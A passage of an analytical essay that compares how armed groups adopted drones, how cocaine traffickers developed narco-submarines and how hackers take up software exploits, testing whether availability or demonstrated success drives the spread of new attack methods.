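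These methods may be spreading through people as well as videos. Press reports in late 2024 claimed that Ukrainian intelligence had sent HTS about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators. According to ABC News, the Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist group in Mali, reportedly receives drone training from Ukraine. Both groups were fighting governments allied with Russia, so Ukraine had a motive to help them, though Russia also had a motive to exaggerate that help.

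The evidence from Mexico is mixed. UZA's *AQSH Meksikadagi jinoiy guruhlarning dron imkoniyatlaridan xavotirda* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report on an internal American assessment, which found that cartels were mainly hiring Colombians who had fought in Ukraine and were also sending their own members there to learn. Rodríguez (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones and cartel members at the front*, describes a video in which a man supposedly serving on the Ukrainian side says he belongs to the Jalisco cartel. People questioned whether the video was authentic, and Mexico's president promised an investigation. A seizure in Sinaloa of equipment like that used in Ukraine is firmer evidence that the technology has spread, but it doesn't show whether the owners learned from a veteran or from the internet.

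If the American assessment is right, the cartels are behaving as al-Qaeda did when it sent people to Hezbollah. It was widely known by 2023 that small drones worked in Ukraine, so a cartel that hires a veteran or risks one of its own members at the front is seeking tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to learn without practice or an experienced teacher.

### Were cheaper drones enough?

Several analysts explain the spread of drones by access alone. Ojo (2025), in *Techno-Caliphate or Terror from the Sky*, argues that jihadist groups have gained air power that only states used to have because drones are affordable and easy to get. Allen (2026), in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, also says that easier access has given non-state actors an advantage.

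Drone use spread faster among non-state groups than among governments. Vision of Humanity counts 16 states that used drones in 2018 and 40 in 2023, while the number of non-state groups rose from six to 91. In the Bass model, when few have adopted and the innovation rate p is very small, the number of adopters grows at a rate of about q, the imitation rate, per year. The figures give ln(91/6)/5, or about 0.54, for non-state groups and ln(40/16)/5, or about 0.18, for states. Governments and armed groups saw drones used in the same wars, but price matters much more to armed groups, which may be why their numbers grew so much faster. There are also far more armed groups than governments, and they started from almost nothing.

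Falling prices fit the timing less well in particular countries. Colombia has had armed groups with plenty of drug money for decades, and they could have bought quadcopters at any time after 2013. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives two counts of the drone attacks there:

| Year | ACLED | Colombian defence ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 |
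| 2024 | 38 | 61 |
| 2025 | 149 | 333 |

By 2025 almost all the major armed groups in Colombia were believed to have armed drones. Drone attacks there had risen from one in 2023 to 38 in 2024, more than any plausible fall in price would explain. Local imitation is a better explanation, since a group that a rival has just bombed from the air has seen that drones work and needs a response. Colombian veterans of the war in Ukraine may have helped too. The rise came about seven years after Islamic State's drone campaign, so videos of that campaign had done little by themselves to spread drones to Colombia.

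Price is also a poor explanation for why groups that already owned drones were slow to arm them. ISWAP and the Sahel affiliate had bought drones and learned to fly them more than two years before their first attacks with armed drones.

The low price of drones explains why all this happened after 2013 and not in the 1990s, when Aum's two helicopters cost $36,000. It also explains why Islamic State could try drones without a peer's example. But local rivals, trainers and workshops explain the timing of adoption since 2013 better than price or the first famous success.

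### Drones without bombs

Al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, had drones and plenty of examples of armed drones to copy, but did not arm its own. In January 2020 it used drones to coordinate and film an assault on an American base at Manda Bay in Kenya. More than five years later, according to Lawfare, it had still not carried out an attack with an armed drone.

Neither hypothesis predicts that al-Shabaab would have drones but not arm them. Islamic State had shown in 2017 that a group could arm drones. JNIM, another al-Qaeda affiliate, was using armed drones from 2023, and a rival of al-Shabaab in Somalia used them in January 2025. Al-Shabaab may have had too few skilled people, or it may have found that its usual bombs and ground assaults worked well enough. The second explanation would match Islamic State's preference for drones over chemicals.

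Al-Shabaab may be late to attack with armed drones. In November 2024 ISWAP was in much the same position. It was using drones and had eight years of examples to learn from, but it had no known attacks with armed drones.

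## Why did drug traffickers build submarines before any rival had shown they worked?

Mexican cartels armed their drones after several other groups had done so, but Colombian cocaine traffickers began building narco-submarines in the 1980s or early 1990s, when no other criminal group was known to have secretly built one and delivered a cargo in it. The traffickers did have strong evidence from navies, which had used submarines to cross seas unnoticed since about 1900.

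Most of these vessels are not really submarines. Ramirez and Bunker (2014), in *Narco-Submarines*, a collection published by a US Army research office, describe four kinds:

- *Low-profile vessels* sit very low in the water but cannot dive.
- *Semi-submersibles* can change how deep they ride, but part of the vessel always stays above the surface.
- *Submarines* can travel completely underwater under their own power.
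- *Towed containers*, or "narco-torpedoes", have no crew, and another boat pulls them along below the surface.

Ramirez and Bunker found photographs of 33 seized vessels. Twenty-two were low-profile vessels, one was a semi-submersible, and ten were submarines or towed containers. They found no clear evidence that traffickers had ever successfully operated a true submarine. Officials and journalists usually call low-profile vessels semi-submersibles too, so most of the "semi-submersibles" in news reports cannot dive.

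### From a towed boat to an ocean crossing

In May 1993, the authorities seized the first documented narco-submarine near the Colombian island of Providencia, while another boat was towing it. It was about seven metres long and could carry one or two tonnes of cocaine. Guerrero Castro (2016), in *Maritime Interdiction in the War on Drugs in Colombia*, thinks we may never know whether traffickers used such vessels earlier. *Uncrewed and Under the Radar*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, dates their development to the 1980s.

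Three very different vessels turned up on Colombia's Caribbean coast in 1994, and a nearly finished one turned up in a Cartagena shipyard the next year. In 2000, a submarine about 30 metres long and less than half built turned up at Facatativá, near Bogotá, high in the Andes and hundreds of miles from the sea. Its estimated cost was $10 million to $25 million. The police never arrested anyone for it.

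The first reported successes date from 2004, when at least four vessels reached Mexico with up to 16 tonnes of cocaine, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Mark Morris, a US Navy captain then posted to Colombia, writes in Ramirez and Bunker's collection that he and his Colombian colleagues had mostly heard rumours of such vessels until late 2006, when the US Coast Guard captured one off Costa Rica with about three tonnes on board. After that, he writes, they "seemed to be everywhere".

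In 2019 three men took a 22-metre vessel carrying 3,068 kilograms of cocaine from Brazil to Spain (Uchôa, 2025, *The Subaquatic Frontier of Drug Trafficking*). It was the first such crossing that the authorities could prove. In July 2025 the Colombian navy seized an empty, uncrewed vessel with a satellite antenna. The navy believed traffickers were testing it, according to CBS News' *Drone "narco sub," equipped with Starlink antenna, seized for the first time*.

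Traffickers still use crewed vessels. In June 2026 authorities seized 2.6 tonnes of cocaine from one off Costa Rica, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Interceptan semisumergible con 2.6 toneladas de cocaína en el Pacífico* (2026). On 12 November the French navy stopped its first such vessel in the Atlantic. The crew sank it with several tonnes on board, and the navy recovered only 146 kilograms (Naval News, *French Navy Intercepts Narco Sub for First Time in Atlantic*, 2026). Five days later French forces stopped another and found no drugs, but arrested two crew members (CBS News, *Suspected "narco sub" intercepted in Atlantic Ocean but no drugs found*).

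For narco-submarines of all kinds, the five dates are:

- *Available:* uncertain, but probably by the 1980s for low-profile vessels, which need mostly ordinary boatbuilding skills.
- *First tried by a non-state actor:* by 1993.
- *First successful:* by 2004.
- *Taken up by a second group:* perhaps by 1994, since that year's three vessels were so different that separate groups may have built them.
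- *In common use:* by 2008 and 2009, when Colombia seized 34 in two years.

A second group may therefore have started a decade before the first known success, which the demonstration hypothesis does not predict. But the record of smuggling is biased in the opposite direction to the record of terrorism, because traffickers hide their successes and navies publicize the failures. Some vessels may have delivered cocaine in the 1990s without outsiders learning of it. Other traffickers could have heard, so some of the early builders may have been imitators.

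### What seizures count

Guerrero Castro's figures, which come from the Colombian navy, show only five seizures from 1993 to 2004 and 78 in the next nine years:

| Year | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels seized | 3 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 1 |

Later figures are patchier. *Under the Radar* (Woolston and Shuldiner, 2025) reports a near-record number of interceptions in 2024. Small Wars Journal's summary of the paper (2025) mentions eight seizures of vessels attempting ocean crossings in 2024 and 2025. RUSI cites a Colombian navy count of ten vessels detected across Latin America in the first half of 2025.

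The number of seizures depends on how many vessels sail and how likely the authorities are to find each one. Morris cites American estimates that a ship with good intelligence about a shipment has a 5 per cent chance of detecting it alone, and a 70 per cent chance with a helicopter and a patrol aircraft. Moving a few aircraft could therefore multiply seizures even if traffickers changed nothing. American forces first detected one of these vessels at sea in 2006 and counted as many as 60 voyages in 2009, so part of the rise is probably because they learned what to look for.

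The fall from 20 seizures in 2009 to six in 2010 is just as hard to interpret. In 2009 Colombia made it a crime to build or use such vessels, which may have deterred some people. Traffickers may also have changed methods, as Morris recalls that they began sending hundreds of small boats along the coast that year, each with 100 to 200 kilograms of cocaine. Or the navy may just have been unlucky in 2010.

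Estimates of how much cocaine travels this way vary even more. In 2009 American officials thought the vessels moved as much as 330 tonnes a year, roughly half of Colombia's potential production as then estimated. The Colombian navy put their share at about 2 per cent in 2013 and 2014. Use may have fallen between those dates, but a drop that large would be surprising. Figures for cocaine seizures in general have the same weakness. The UN's drugs and crime office, UNODC, reports that South America's share of the cocaine seized worldwide rose from 40 per cent in 1998 to 64 per cent in 2024, as governments tried harder to stop the drug before it left the region.

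### Did enforcement push traffickers into it?

The usual explanation is that traffickers built their own vessels because they were losing too many planes and boats to government enforcement. In the 1980s the United States began using military radar, aircraft and ships against drug trafficking, and Uchôa writes that this effectively closed the air routes into southern Florida. Ramirez writes that better radar also exposed speedboats in the early 1990s.

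The timing supports this explanation for aircraft better than for speedboats. In an essay in Ramirez and Bunker's collection, Guerrero Castro writes that the Colombian coast guard bought its first boats, which were slow, in 1994. It gained some ability to stop speedboats only in 1998, a year after an agreement with the United States on policing the sea took effect. The first documented narco-submarine is older than any of these measures, so they can't explain why traffickers started building submarines, though they may help explain the rise in the mid-2000s.

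Traffickers kept using the older methods despite enforcement. Morris found that speedboats were still the main method in the Caribbean in 2006, and they accounted for 55 per cent of the cocaine the Colombian navy seized in 2013 and 2014. Pulzo's *Fuerza Naval del Caribe inhabilita tres embarcaciones usadas para envío de droga* (2026) reports that the navy disabled two speedboats and a semi-submersible in the same operation. Enforcement seems to have made alternatives worth trying without forcing traffickers to abandon the older methods.

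Enforcement has since become far more violent. Between September and early November 2025, American strikes on alleged drug boats killed at least 64 people, two of them on a semi-submersible. RUSI argues that such strikes make uncrewed vessels more attractive. This is plausible, but the Colombian navy seized the uncrewed vessel two months before the strikes began. The navy had already found a small forerunner at an abandoned camp in 2014, and Spanish police had found three under construction near Cádiz in 2022.

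### What a delivery is worth

Traffickers did not need much confidence in a new vessel to try it, because it cost so little compared with its cargo. The table uses Ramirez and Bunker's estimates, and its last column divides the vessel's cost by the cargo's value to give the share of trips that must succeed to pay for the vessels.

| Vessel | Cost | Cargo | Value of cargo | Trips that must succeed |
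|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-profile vessel | $1 million | 10 tonnes | $200 million | 0.5% |
| Semi-submersible | $1 million | 2 tonnes | $40 million | 2.5% |
| Submarine | $4 million | 10 tonnes | $200 million | 2% |

This calculation uses the highest costs and largest cargoes in the estimates, and leaves out the crew, the fuel and the cocaine itself. The cargo values are also too high for many Colombian groups, which hand the drugs to others in Central America or Mexico. But even a group that kept only a tenth of the value would recover the cost of a low-profile vessel if one trip in 20 succeeded. The real success rate was apparently much higher. By June 2012, American officials had recorded 214 voyages and disrupted only 45 of them, or 21 per cent.

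A low-profile vessel costs $1 million. If it carries a cargo worth $200 million and is half a percentage point less likely to be lost than a speedboat, it saves that much on average. A trafficker who already has speedboats therefore has good reason to build one even if they only suspect that it is slightly harder to find. Proof from a rival would be useful, but waiting for it could cost more in lost cargo than building the vessel.

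The cargo's value also let traffickers afford failures, since one full delivery would pay for 200 low-profile vessels. Aum Shinrikyo earned nothing from its weapons, so it had to fund each new attempt from other sources.

Larger harvests have made failures even less costly. The Week's *Narco subs are helping to fuel a global cocaine surge* quotes Matt Donahue, a former head of global operations at the DEA, as saying that losing drugs "doesn't even matter to them anymore" because traffickers have so much. The United Nations estimated Colombia's annual cocaine production at 3,000 tonnes, about eight times the 2012 figure.

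RUSI makes a similar calculation for uncrewed vessels. The equipment for remote control would cost at most $50,000, less than two kilograms of cocaine at the American wholesale price of $30,000 a kilogram. Leaving out a crew of three would make room for another 240 kilograms, worth about $7 million. The vessel seized in 2025 could carry about 1.5 tonnes, so the extra 240 kilograms would be 16 per cent of its cargo. But nobody would be on board to fix a breakdown, and if the lack of a crew caused more than about one in six otherwise successful trips to fail, the traffickers would lose money on the change. That risk may be why they were testing the vessel empty.

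### How the designs spread

According to one popular story, Pablo Escobar, the leader of the Medellín cartel, got the idea for drug submarines from a James Bond film and hired a Russian and an English engineer. In another, the rival Cali cartel tried to buy a submarine from the former Soviet Union. If either story is true, traffickers got the idea from states or from films about them.

The ambitious projects did not lead to the method that became common. The submarines of 1994 and 1995 reportedly drew on formal naval engineering, and the one at Facatativá supposedly had a Russian design, but none is known to have delivered a cargo. The many vessels the navy recorded after 2005 were closer to ordinary speedboats and fishing boats. Builders made them in coastal areas where people had long built and repaired their own boats. States had already shown what a submarine could do, but local boatbuilders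 had more of the skill that the traffickers needed.

In *Innovation in the War on Drugs* (2018), Guerrero Castro uses court documents to show how one of these businesses worked. The builders were often independent of the people who owned the cocaine. One builder, who later made a plea bargain, took plans to possible customers and told them about his earlier successes. His organisation had sites in Colombia and Ecuador, and some workers moved between them. Crewmen tested the vessels and reported back to the builders.

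Under this arrangement, a builder might take the risk of trying a new type of vessel, while the cocaine owner waited to hear that it had worked before paying for one. The sales pitch gave the owner private evidence of other traffickers' success. If many customers behaved this way, the demonstration hypothesis would describe the buyers fairly well, even though it fails for the earliest builders.

Guerrero Castro doubts that trafficking groups passed plans for the vessels to one another. He thinks groups that had little reason to cooperate picked up the general idea and worked out their own versions, which he calls "dispersed peer innovation". Even vessels from the same shipyard differed. However, people did carry some skills from place to place, as they had with suicide attacks and drones. Residents of La Guajira, on the Caribbean coast, told him that the builders of a vessel found there had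 come from the Pacific.

Ramirez sees more order in this history. He divides it into experiments until 2004, a short prototype phase, and a mature phase from 2007 with increasingly standard designs, and Uchôa adopts the same division. Guerrero Castro objects that several approaches continued side by side. He writes in *Narcosubs* that the only vessel seized in the first part of 2018 looked like a technical step backwards. The navy had captured the first electric one a year earlier. Guerrero Castro's account fits this variety better, though Ramirez is right that later vessels generally carried more and went further.

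### Do traffickers learn faster than terrorists?

Profit gives traffickers a clear measure of success. The owner of the cocaine knows within days or weeks whether it arrived, and a builder can't easily pretend that it did. Asahara's lieutenants could exaggerate their progress for years because nobody was waiting for a delivery. A trafficker can also fail without much publicity, repeat the trip and use the money from one success to pay for the next experiment. In Diálogo's *Autonomous Narco Submarines*, Uchôa says that criminal organisations make innovation a permanent part of their strategy once surplus profits can finance it.

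The builders and owners also avoid most of the danger because they rarely sail. The crews, who call the vessels coffins, are often fishermen with few other ways to earn so much. Before the 2009 law, a crew that sank its vessel in time also destroyed the evidence, and the navy had to rescue the men instead of arresting them. The organisation could therefore lose little more than a boat and some cocaine on a failed trip.

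Traffickers seeking profit would quickly abandon designs that sank, however, but they would be slow to learn which of several adequate designs was best. If the authorities catch 25 per cent of vessels of an old design and 10 per cent of a better one, a successful trip is only 1.2 times as likely with the better design (0.90/0.75). A trafficker who began with no opinion would need about 13 successes in a row before the odds favoured the better design by ten to one. Few designs can have made that many trips if builders kept changing them. This may be one reason why the designs stayed so varied.

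The dates don't show that traffickers are faster either. Narco-submarines took about 15 years to go from the first documented vessel to common use, while armed consumer drones took about eight years from the first known attempt. The comparison is unfair to the traffickers, because a group can buy a drone but has to build a submarine. But even after decades of effort and with enormous profits available, traffickers still rely mostly on vessels that cannot dive.

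Islamic State also learned quickly with drones, without making any profit, because it lost little in each trial. Being able to repeat trials with little loss may matter more than money, though money pays for many of the trials. Most terrorist attacks offer fewer chances to learn, since the attackers often die and even a failed attack can lead police to the rest of the group.

Terrorists have shown little interest in copying the traffickers' submarines. Admiral James Stavridis, a former head of the US military command for Latin America, warned in 2014 that narco-submarines could carry extremists or weapons of mass destruction. In 2016, Guerrero Castro wrote that every vessel discovered so far had been for drugs. Other groups had by then seen more than 20 years of seizures and at least a decade of reported deliveries, but few terrorist groups need to move several tonnes of cargo across an ocean.

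## Do hackers use a tool once it exists or once someone shows that it works?

Computer crime provides thousands of dated cases, far more than drones or narco-submarines do. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its owner would forbid. An *exploit* is code that uses a vulnerability. A *proof of concept* is a basic exploit that someone, usually a security researcher, writes to show that a flaw is real. Public databases record when most flaws became known and often when exploit code appeared. Network sensors record attempted attacks, so researchers can compare the attacks before and after each date.

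A published proof-of-concept exploit shows that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has profited from it. It also gives readers a copy of the tool, whereas people who watch a video of a drone still have to buy one. It is therefore hard to tell whether attackers respond to the evidence that an exploit works or to its availability.

### Most known flaws go unused

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) compared 192,035 flaws published by the end of 2022 with six and a half years of attack records from four organisations. Attackers had tried to exploit 12,243 of them, or 6.4 per cent. The share seems stable, since Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* cites a 2024 study that also put it at about 6 per cent. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of the exploited flaws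 never appear in attacks on more than 0.02 per cent of organisations.

These figures include every recorded attempt, successful or not, and probably some harmless tests by researchers. They leave out attacks that the sensors didn't recognise.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a much shorter catalogue of flaws it knows attackers have used. It held 866 flaws, less than half a per cent of all those published, when Jacobs and colleagues collected their data. They found that it covered only 5.9 per cent of the nearly 8,000 flaws that attackers tried in December 2022, so a count based on it alone would miss most of them.

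The number of flaws known to be exploited has grown more slowly than the number published. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) uses the security company's own, broader list of exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, 45 per cent more flaws were published than in the previous six months, but the number newly known to be exploited rose by only 10 per cent. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. They may still exploit some of the newer flaws later, since 30 per cent of those on the 2026 list had been public for more than a year before anyone reported an attack.

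A published flaw isn't yet available in the sense used here, because somebody still has to write an exploit and most criminals can't. The fact that attackers leave most known flaws alone is therefore weak evidence against the availability hypothesis. A fairer test is whether attacks increase once working code is public.

### What published code changes

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction v7* gives figures for flaws published since 2017. Exploit code existed for 6.5 per cent of them, attackers had used 3.7 per cent, and 1.3 per cent fell into both groups. Dividing these figures gives the chance of an attack with and without public code:

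| | Share of all flaws | Share of these that attackers used |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit code public | 6.5% | 20% |
| No exploit code public | 93.5% | 2.6% |

A flaw with public code was therefore almost eight times as likely to be attacked. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, an earlier volume in the same series, reported a figure of seven times. It also found that the number of detected attacks rises fivefold when exploit code is published.

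The fivefold rise is better evidence than a comparison between different flaws. Researchers are more likely to write code for flaws in popular software, which would attract criminals anyway, so such a comparison exaggerates the effect of the code. A rise over time avoids that problem, but security companies can use public code to set their sensors to detect attacks, so some of the increase may be attacks that they would previously have missed.

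Ease of use also seems to matter. Metasploit is a free toolkit for security testers that packages exploits so they take less skill to run. In the data of Jacobs and colleagues, about 60 per cent of the flaws that Metasploit covered were attacked within 30 days, compared with about 4 per cent of all flaws. Metasploit's developers choose useful flaws to cover, so part of this gap reflects their judgement. Still, all public exploit code shows that a flaw can be exploited, and packaging mainly makes the code easier to use. If that ease attracts more attackers, the availability hypothesis explains the difference better.

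Attackers do not need public code to carry out an attack, and its release does not always lead to one. Cyentia's figures imply that about 65 per cent of the flaws attackers used had no public code in the archives it searched, so attackers must have written, bought or shared their own. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, examined flaws disclosed in 2023. It found no known attacks on 72 per cent of those with a public exploit or proof of concept, and no consistent link between when an exploit was released and when it was first used.

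Mandiant thinks the difficulty of an attack and the value of the target better predict when it will happen. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* describes two of Mandiant's examples. Attackers quickly used a flaw in a payments add-on for WordPress, the website software, once an exploit was public. They took much longer to use a flaw in Fortinet's network security equipment, although it received immediate publicity and also had public exploits. The Fortinet flaw was much harder to exploit reliably.

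### What happens after a secret attack becomes public

Attackers exploit some flaws, called *zero-days*, before they are disclosed or before a fix exists. The first attackers to use a zero-day have proved that it works, but other criminals usually don't know that.

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for attacks that exploited software flaws before the flaws became public, known as zero-day attacks. They used data from 11 million computers running software from Symantec, an antivirus company. They started with malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and checked whether anyone had downloaded the same files before those flaws were disclosed. They found 18 zero-days from 2008 to 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as zero-days. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and 15 of the 18 flaws were each used against fewer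 than 1,000 of the computers.

After a flaw was disclosed, the number of attacks using it increased by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, and the number of different malicious files also rose steeply. Bilge and Dumitras think the most likely cause is extensive reuse of "field-proven exploits". If so, a few groups used each flaw quietly for months and many others followed once its existence was public, as the demonstration hypothesis predicts.

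The size of the increase is less reliable than its direction, because Bilge and Dumitras compared two different measures: downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. Disclosure also removes the original attackers' reason to be discreet, so part of a sudden rise can come from them. The group that broke into the security company RSA in 2011 sent its exploit to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to use it as much as possible while it still worked.

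Disclosure also shows other criminals where to look and may give them a sample to copy. Before then, they could not have used the exploit even if they had been certain it worked. The study shows that secrecy kept use low, but while the exploit was secret, other criminals lacked both the exploit and proof that it worked.

### The attacker who avoids work

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain the reuse of old exploits by cost. Their model covers criminals who attack large numbers of computers and don't much care whose they are. Writing a new exploit is expensive, while continuing with an old one costs almost nothing. In a simplified version of the model that considers only the next exploit, writing it is worthwhile if

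rN(Δθ) / (λ + δ) > C

where C is the cost of the exploit, r is the yearly income from each computer, N is the number of potential targets and Δθ is the extra share of them that the new exploit can reach. The rate at which owners fix their computers is λ, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income.

Suppose there are 10 million computers and a new exploit would reach another 1 per cent of them, or 100,000. If each earns the attacker $2 a year and λ + δ is 1, the exploit is worth $200,000. An attacker would pay $100,000 for it but not $300,000. If the attacker can already break into the version of the program that has the new flaw, Δθ is zero and the exploit is worth nothing to them.

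The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will mostly use one exploit per version of a program. Allodi and colleagues tested this on about two million records of paired attacks from Symantec. Pairs that targeted the same flaw twice were by far the most common. The apparent exception, Internet Explorer, was due to a single pair of flaws whose exploits shared nearly all their code, so the second took almost no work to write. The results for server software were less clear.

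Attackers also kept using old exploits for a long time. When two attacks were 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit in about 20 per cent of cases. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the research, found that attackers typically used an exploit for two years before replacing it with a new one.

The model explains the choice of exploits better than it explains these delays. In the simplified version above, any exploit worth writing is worth writing immediately, because waiting only postpones the income. Allodi and colleagues derive a waiting time by adding a condition about marginal profit. They acknowledge that the delays may also have other causes, including a shortage of people who can write exploits and difficulty finding suppliers.

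Hoffman saw terrorists' loyalty to the gun and the bomb as a sign of caution. The work-averse attacker is just as loyal to old methods but has no particular fear of failure. A hacker who doubts that a new exploit will work and one who can't be bothered to write it would both reuse old ones, so reuse alone is weak evidence that hackers wait for proof. The difference matters for prediction because making exploits easier to write would change the second hacker's behaviour but not necessarily the first's. AI may already be making them easier to write. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes a zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI.

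### Mirai and EternalBlue

Mirai was a program that took over internet-connected cameras, routers and similar devices and used them to flood websites with traffic. It relied on a well-known weakness, that many owners had never changed the factory passwords. In 2012 an anonymous researcher had taken over about 420,000 devices in the same way to survey the internet, and criminals had also built networks of hijacked devices before Mirai.

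In September 2016 Mirai's operators forced the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers computer crime, offline. Ten days later, on 30 September, one of them published the source code. Level 3, a telecommunications company, counted 213,000 infected devices before the release and 493,000 by mid-October. On 21 October a Mirai attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach. In late November a variant disrupted the connections of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. Criminals have kept adapting the code since, and they used one descendant, Aisuru, in record-breaking attacks in 2025.

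The devices' security and price changed little that autumn, so a gradual rise in availability can't explain such a sudden spread. But the attack on Krebs and the release of the code came so close together that it's impossible to tell from the dates whether the tool spread because the attack proved it worked or because the code became available. The makers of Mirai's descendants reused its code, which suggests that they needed the code itself, since people who needed only the idea could have written their own versions after 2012.

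The dates are clearer for EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly used in secret for years. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Within two weeks, internet scans found tens of thousands of computers with a backdoor from the same leak. By early May, criminals were using EternalBlue to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

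The famous outbreaks came later, starting on 12 May with WannaCry, which locked files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. NotPetya followed on 27 June and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, so neither is good evidence about non-state actors.

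The cryptocurrency criminals are better evidence because they used the exploit before WannaCry made it famous, although its origin in the NSA already strongly suggested that it worked. The flaw had been public for a month before the leak without any known wave of attacks. Then, on 14 April, the leak let anyone download an exploit that a state had built and used.

Another Windows flaw, BlueKeep, comes closer to separating the effect of proof from that of availability. Microsoft released a fix in May 2019 and warned that criminals could use the flaw to spread an outbreak like WannaCry. Within weeks several researchers had shown that they could exploit it, but they kept their code private. No mass attacks followed that summer. Metasploit's developers released a public exploit on 6 September, and in early November researchers detected the first known mass attacks, which used code based on it.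 Because criminals had seen proof for months but acted only after they had the tool, the case suggests that availability mattered more. It is only one case, though, and the attacks were clumsy and often just crashed the target.

### Stolen cars and a hobby device

For years, thieves in the United States rarely exploited another known kind of weakness. Many Kias and Hyundais sold there from about 2011 to 2021 had no electronic immobiliser, a device that stops an engine from starting without the right key. Other manufacturers had fitted them to nearly all their cars by the middle of that period.

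Thefts of Kias and Hyundais rose first in Milwaukee, where the two makes accounted for about two thirds of the cars stolen in 2021. In the summer of 2022, videos on TikTok and YouTube showed teenagers stealing and driving them, and thefts rose across the country. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which American insurers fund, recorded 1.6 theft claims per 1,000 insured Kias and Hyundais in the first half of 2020 and 11.2 in the first half of 2023. By February 2023 the US road safety regulator had linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

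The five dates for this weakness are:

- *Available:* about 2011.
- *First tried by a non-state actor:* unknown, but by 2020.
- *First successful:* by 2020.
- *Taken up by a second group:* by 2021, in Milwaukee.
- *In common use:* from the second half of 2022.

Thieves had access to the cars for roughly a decade, and the cars became no easier to steal in 2022. This is one of the clearest cases of a demonstration setting off widespread use. Thieves first copied one another locally, much as Colombian armed groups later did with drones, and the videos then reached everyone else. But the videos taught the method as well as showing that it worked, so a thief who already wanted a Kia may have lacked only the instructions.

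The demonstration led to thefts only where cars had the weakness. Canada has required immobilisers on new cars since 2007, and it saw no similar wave of thefts although Canadians could watch the same videos. In the United States, the manufacturers offered a software update, and insurers later found that theft claims were about half as frequent among cars that had received it.

Another set of viral videos, featuring the Flipper Zero, had much less effect. The Flipper Zero is a pocket-sized device that can read and copy some radio signals and access cards. It cost about $170 at launch, and hobbyists and security testers use it to study locks, remote controls and similar equipment. Soon after it began reaching buyers in early 2022, videos showed people seeming to open cars and cause other mischief with it, though many were apparently staged. Amazon stopped selling it in 2023, and in February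 2024 the Canadian government announced that it would ban the device to fight car theft. A month later, officials said they would instead restrict the device to legitimate users.

Documented misuse has mostly been a nuisance, such as filling nearby phones with pop-up messages. The manufacturer said it knew of no car thefts involving the device, and security researchers pointed out that it could not defeat the protection on most modern cars. Professional thieves already had more effective equipment. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported a trade in add-on software that its sellers claimed could unlock many recent models, so serious misuse may yet grow. But by then the device had been on sale for three years, had received plenty of publicity and had hundreds of thousands of buyers.

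The Flipper Zero was easier to obtain than most criminal tools, and videos made it look powerful. But it gave car thieves little help, so there was no success for others to copy. The Kia videos, by contrast, showed a method that worked. Anyone who predicts misuse from a tool's popularity online can easily confuse the two cases.

### Criminals who go first

Some criminal groups use new attacks without waiting for others to prove them. The best known is Cl0p, which steals data from many organisations at once and threatens to publish it. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Look What You Made Us Patch* that the hackers most closely associated with Cl0p used zero-days in four of the five years from 2021 to 2025. In 2025 they were exploiting flaws in Oracle's business software by 9 August, weeks before a fix was available. In late September they began emailing executives at the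 companies they said they had robbed. The Record reports that hundreds of organisations received such emails.

Cl0p was a first adopter of each exploit, but it had its own experience with the general method. Its campaigns of 2021, 2023 and 2024 all used flaws in products that businesses use to transfer large files. The 2023 campaign alone affected more than 2,700 organisations by one count. When the group turned to Oracle's software, it already knew that stealing data through one widely used product could be profitable, so most of its risk was in the exploit rather than the business model.

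Groups like Cl0p are still a minority of zero-day users. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025 and linked nine to financially motivated groups, compared with five in 2024 and ten in 2023. Governments and the companies that sell them spying tools accounted for most of the zero-days with a known user. The criminal share could be higher, since the users of some zero-days are unknown.

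Yet criminals' zero-days can cause serious damage. Rapid7's *2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (2024) found that attackers had exploited 53 per cent of the new flaws behind widespread attacks before the manufacturer could release a fix. A theory that criminals only follow others would not explain many of the largest incidents.

The average time from a fix to the first attack has also fallen, from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2025, according to Google estimates reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that the first attack came before the fix. Kutscher (2026) concludes in *M-Trends 2026* that exploitation now routinely begins before a fix exists.

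VulnCheck's figures look very different. For flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had used 23 per cent of these flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29 per cent in 2025.

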